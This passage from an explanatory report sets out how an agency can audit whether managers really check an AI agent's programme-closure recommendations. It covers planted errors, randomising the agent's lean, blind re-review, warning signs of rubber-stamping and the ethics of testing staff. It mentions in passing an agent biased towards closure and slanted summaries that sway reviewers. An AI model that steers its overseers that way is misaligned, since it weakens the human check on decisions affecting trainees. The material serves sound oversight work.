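The heart-sound experiment shows why the choice matters. In the first block, participants were less accurate than the AI (81% against 90%). In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, they scored 58%, which was far better than the AI but below their unaided accuracy.

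The agency should at least require that final verdicts are no worse than first verdicts. If the agent is very accurate, the agency should also check whether the managers' involvement improves on the agent's answers. Both comparisons require cases with a known right answer.

### Planting errors

One way to create such a case is to plant an error. The review officer takes the file of a programme that closed years ago, changes its name and dates, and puts a mistake in the agent's summary. The summary might report 140 placements where the records show 104, or quote an interview that doesn't exist. The manager must be able to find the mistake from the material provided, because otherwise the result will depend only on luck.

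A manager should be counted as catching a planted error only if they identify it, because otherwise someone who rejected every proposal would score 100%. The test should also include similar files without planted errors, to show how often managers object to sound work.

If managers catch 50 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for their catch rate is approximately

0.5 ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.5 ± 0.098,

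or 40% to 60%. This is precise enough to show that the review misses a lot, but the precision soon disappears if the agency divides the results. With 25 errors of each of four kinds, the margin for each kind is about 20 points. With ten errors per manager, it is about 31 points for each manager, which is much too wide for ranking them.

The ±10 points also assumes that the 100 results are independent. If some managers are much more careful than others, ten results from one manager provide less information than single results from ten managers. With ten managers and a modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same manager, the margin grows to

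9.8 × √(1 + 9 × 0.1) = 13.5 points.

Testing whether a new notice improves the catch rate takes many more errors. With 100 errors under the old notice and 100 under the new one, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, so a rise from 50% to 60% could be chance. An agency would need nearly 400 errors under each notice to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, so several agencies would probably have to pool their results.

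The catch rate can also be used to estimate roughly how many real errors get through. If managers found 12 real errors last year and catch half of the planted ones, there were probably about 24 real errors, 12 of which nobody noticed. With a catch rate of 40% the total would be 30, and with 60% it would be 20. This works only if real errors are about as easy to find as planted ones. Real errors are probably harder to find, because the review officer can plant only the kinds of mistakes someone has thought of.

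Managers could also catch every planted error and still follow the agent on every question of judgment.

### Randomising the agent's lean

The agency can measure that kind of influence by randomising which option the agent favours, as the Anthropic trial did, on choices where either option would be fine. For example, the manager might choose between two equally good rooms for a staff meeting or two layouts for a quarterly report.

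Suppose that managers face 50 of these choices when the agent leans towards the first option and 50 when it leans towards the second. If they pick the first option in 35 of the first 50 and 20 of the second 50, the difference is 70% − 40% = 30 percentage points. When the choice rates are near 50%, the margin of error for such a difference is

1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 50 + 0.25 ÷ 50) = 0.196,

or about 20 points. The agency can therefore conclude that the agent influences its managers, but the true difference might be anywhere from about 10 to 50 points. A result of 10 points would be compatible with no influence at all.

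Showing that a safeguard reduces the influence is harder still. The agency would have to measure the difference with and without the safeguard and compare the two. With 50 choices in each of the four groups, the margin of error on that comparison is about 28 points, so the test might well miss a drop in influence from 30 points to 10. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 384 choices in each group, or more than 1,500 altogether.

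Harmless choices may also be a poor guide to serious ones. Managers might follow the agent about a meeting room because they don't care, but resist it when trainees could lose a service. Or they might defer more on serious decisions because those are harder. The agency can test more realistic conditions by having managers review old, closed files with a randomly assigned lean. The questions would be serious, but the managers' answers wouldn't affect the people in the files.

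### Reviewing decisions again without the AI

The agency should combine tests on invented or harmless cases with blind re-review of real decisions. It takes a random sample of decisions and gives each to a second manager, who sees neither the agent's material nor the first manager's verdict. The second manager must work from the original records, because two managers who read the same slanted summary may agree for the wrong reason.

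The sample should include rejections as well as approvals. If the agency checks only approved closures, it will miss programmes that stayed open but perhaps should have closed.

Managers disagree with one another even without an AI, so the agency also needs to compare decisions made with the agent to decisions made without it. Suppose the second manager would have decided differently in 21 of 60 decisions made with the agent (35%) and 12 of 60 made without it (20%). The difference is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16, so it could be due to chance. The two groups of files should also be similar, ideally because the agency assigned them at random. Otherwise, the agent might have received the more difficult ones.

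If the two managers disagree, that doesn't show which one was right. They might also agree on a bad decision because they share a habit, such as underrating evening classes, or because both privately consulted the same chatbot. A pattern across decisions is often the most useful result. For example, if second managers keep programmes open much more often than first managers who used the agent, the agency should check whether the agent is biased towards closure.

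Where possible, the second review should happen before the decision takes effect, so the agency can reconsider a doubtful closure while the trainees still have their classes.

### Warning signs in ordinary records

The agency can use its own records to spot possible problems between tests. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy doctor to detect malfunctions, because they can monitor many cases at once. For the same reason, the review officer should watch the totals and not expect individual managers to notice a trend.

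An approval rate that never changes is one warning sign. If one in ten of a manager's 40 monthly proposals deserves rejection, a careful manager would approve all 40 in only about 1.5% of months (0.9⁴⁰), even without ever rejecting a good one. Approving everything month after month would be very suspicious. But if only one in a hundred deserves rejection, a careful manager would approve all 40 in about two-thirds of months. The review officer therefore needs an estimate of how many proposals deserve rejection, which blind re-review can help provide. An approval rate that stays the same after the agency installs a much worse version of the agent is also worrying.

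Reasons that repeat the AI's wording are another sign. The review officer can compare the manager's reason for the final verdict with the agent's text and the manager's first reason. If the first reason was "few trainees keep their jobs" and the final one is the agent's sentence about "suboptimal cost-effectiveness", the manager may have simply adopted the agent's argument. But the manager may have found it convincing for good reasons, or the manager and the agent may have taken the phrase from the same document. Different wording proves little, because the manager could ask a chatbot to rephrase the agent's text.

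A manager who gives a first verdict within seconds can't have read 20 documents. A long review time is weaker evidence that the manager did read them, since the file may have been open while the manager was away. If the agency set a ten-minute minimum, careless managers would wait it out without reading. The review officer could instead ask a manager about a few randomly selected cases soon after the decision, including which document mattered most and what would have changed the verdict.

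Managers who know the agency judges them by these signs can easily avoid showing them by rewording their reasons or rejecting an occasional proposal. The agency should therefore use the signs to decide where to investigate, not to set targets or award bonuses. A problem that affects many managers probably comes from too many cases or too little time, which only the agency can fix.

### Limits on testing people at work

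Planting errors deceives employees about particular files, so the agency should ask for their agreement first. It can tell managers that some files will contain deliberate mistakes without saying which ones. This may make them more careful, but if the testing is permanent, the results will still reflect their normal working conditions. Schlicker and colleagues, whose AI failed by design, had an ethics board's approval, got participants' consent beforehand and debriefed them afterwards.

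The heart sounds in that experiment were recordings, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers. An agency should protect the people its decisions affect just as carefully, by planting errors only in copies of old files that cannot trigger any real action. If it planted 100 errors in live files and managers missed half, they would approve 50 faulty files. Even if the agency then stopped 98% of those, one would be expected to get through. The agency should also keep a list of the planted errors so that none ends up in the archive as fact.

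The agency shouldn't invent accusations about real people or give managers test files when urgent cases are waiting. It should tell managers soon after a test which errors they missed, and it shouldn't discipline anyone over a few results that could easily be due to chance.

If the agency randomises which option the agent favours, it should tell managers that it sometimes does this, and test it on real decisions only if nobody would be worse off under either option. Closing one of two training programmes would not qualify, even if the evidence for each were evenly balanced, because chance would partly decide which trainees lost their classes.
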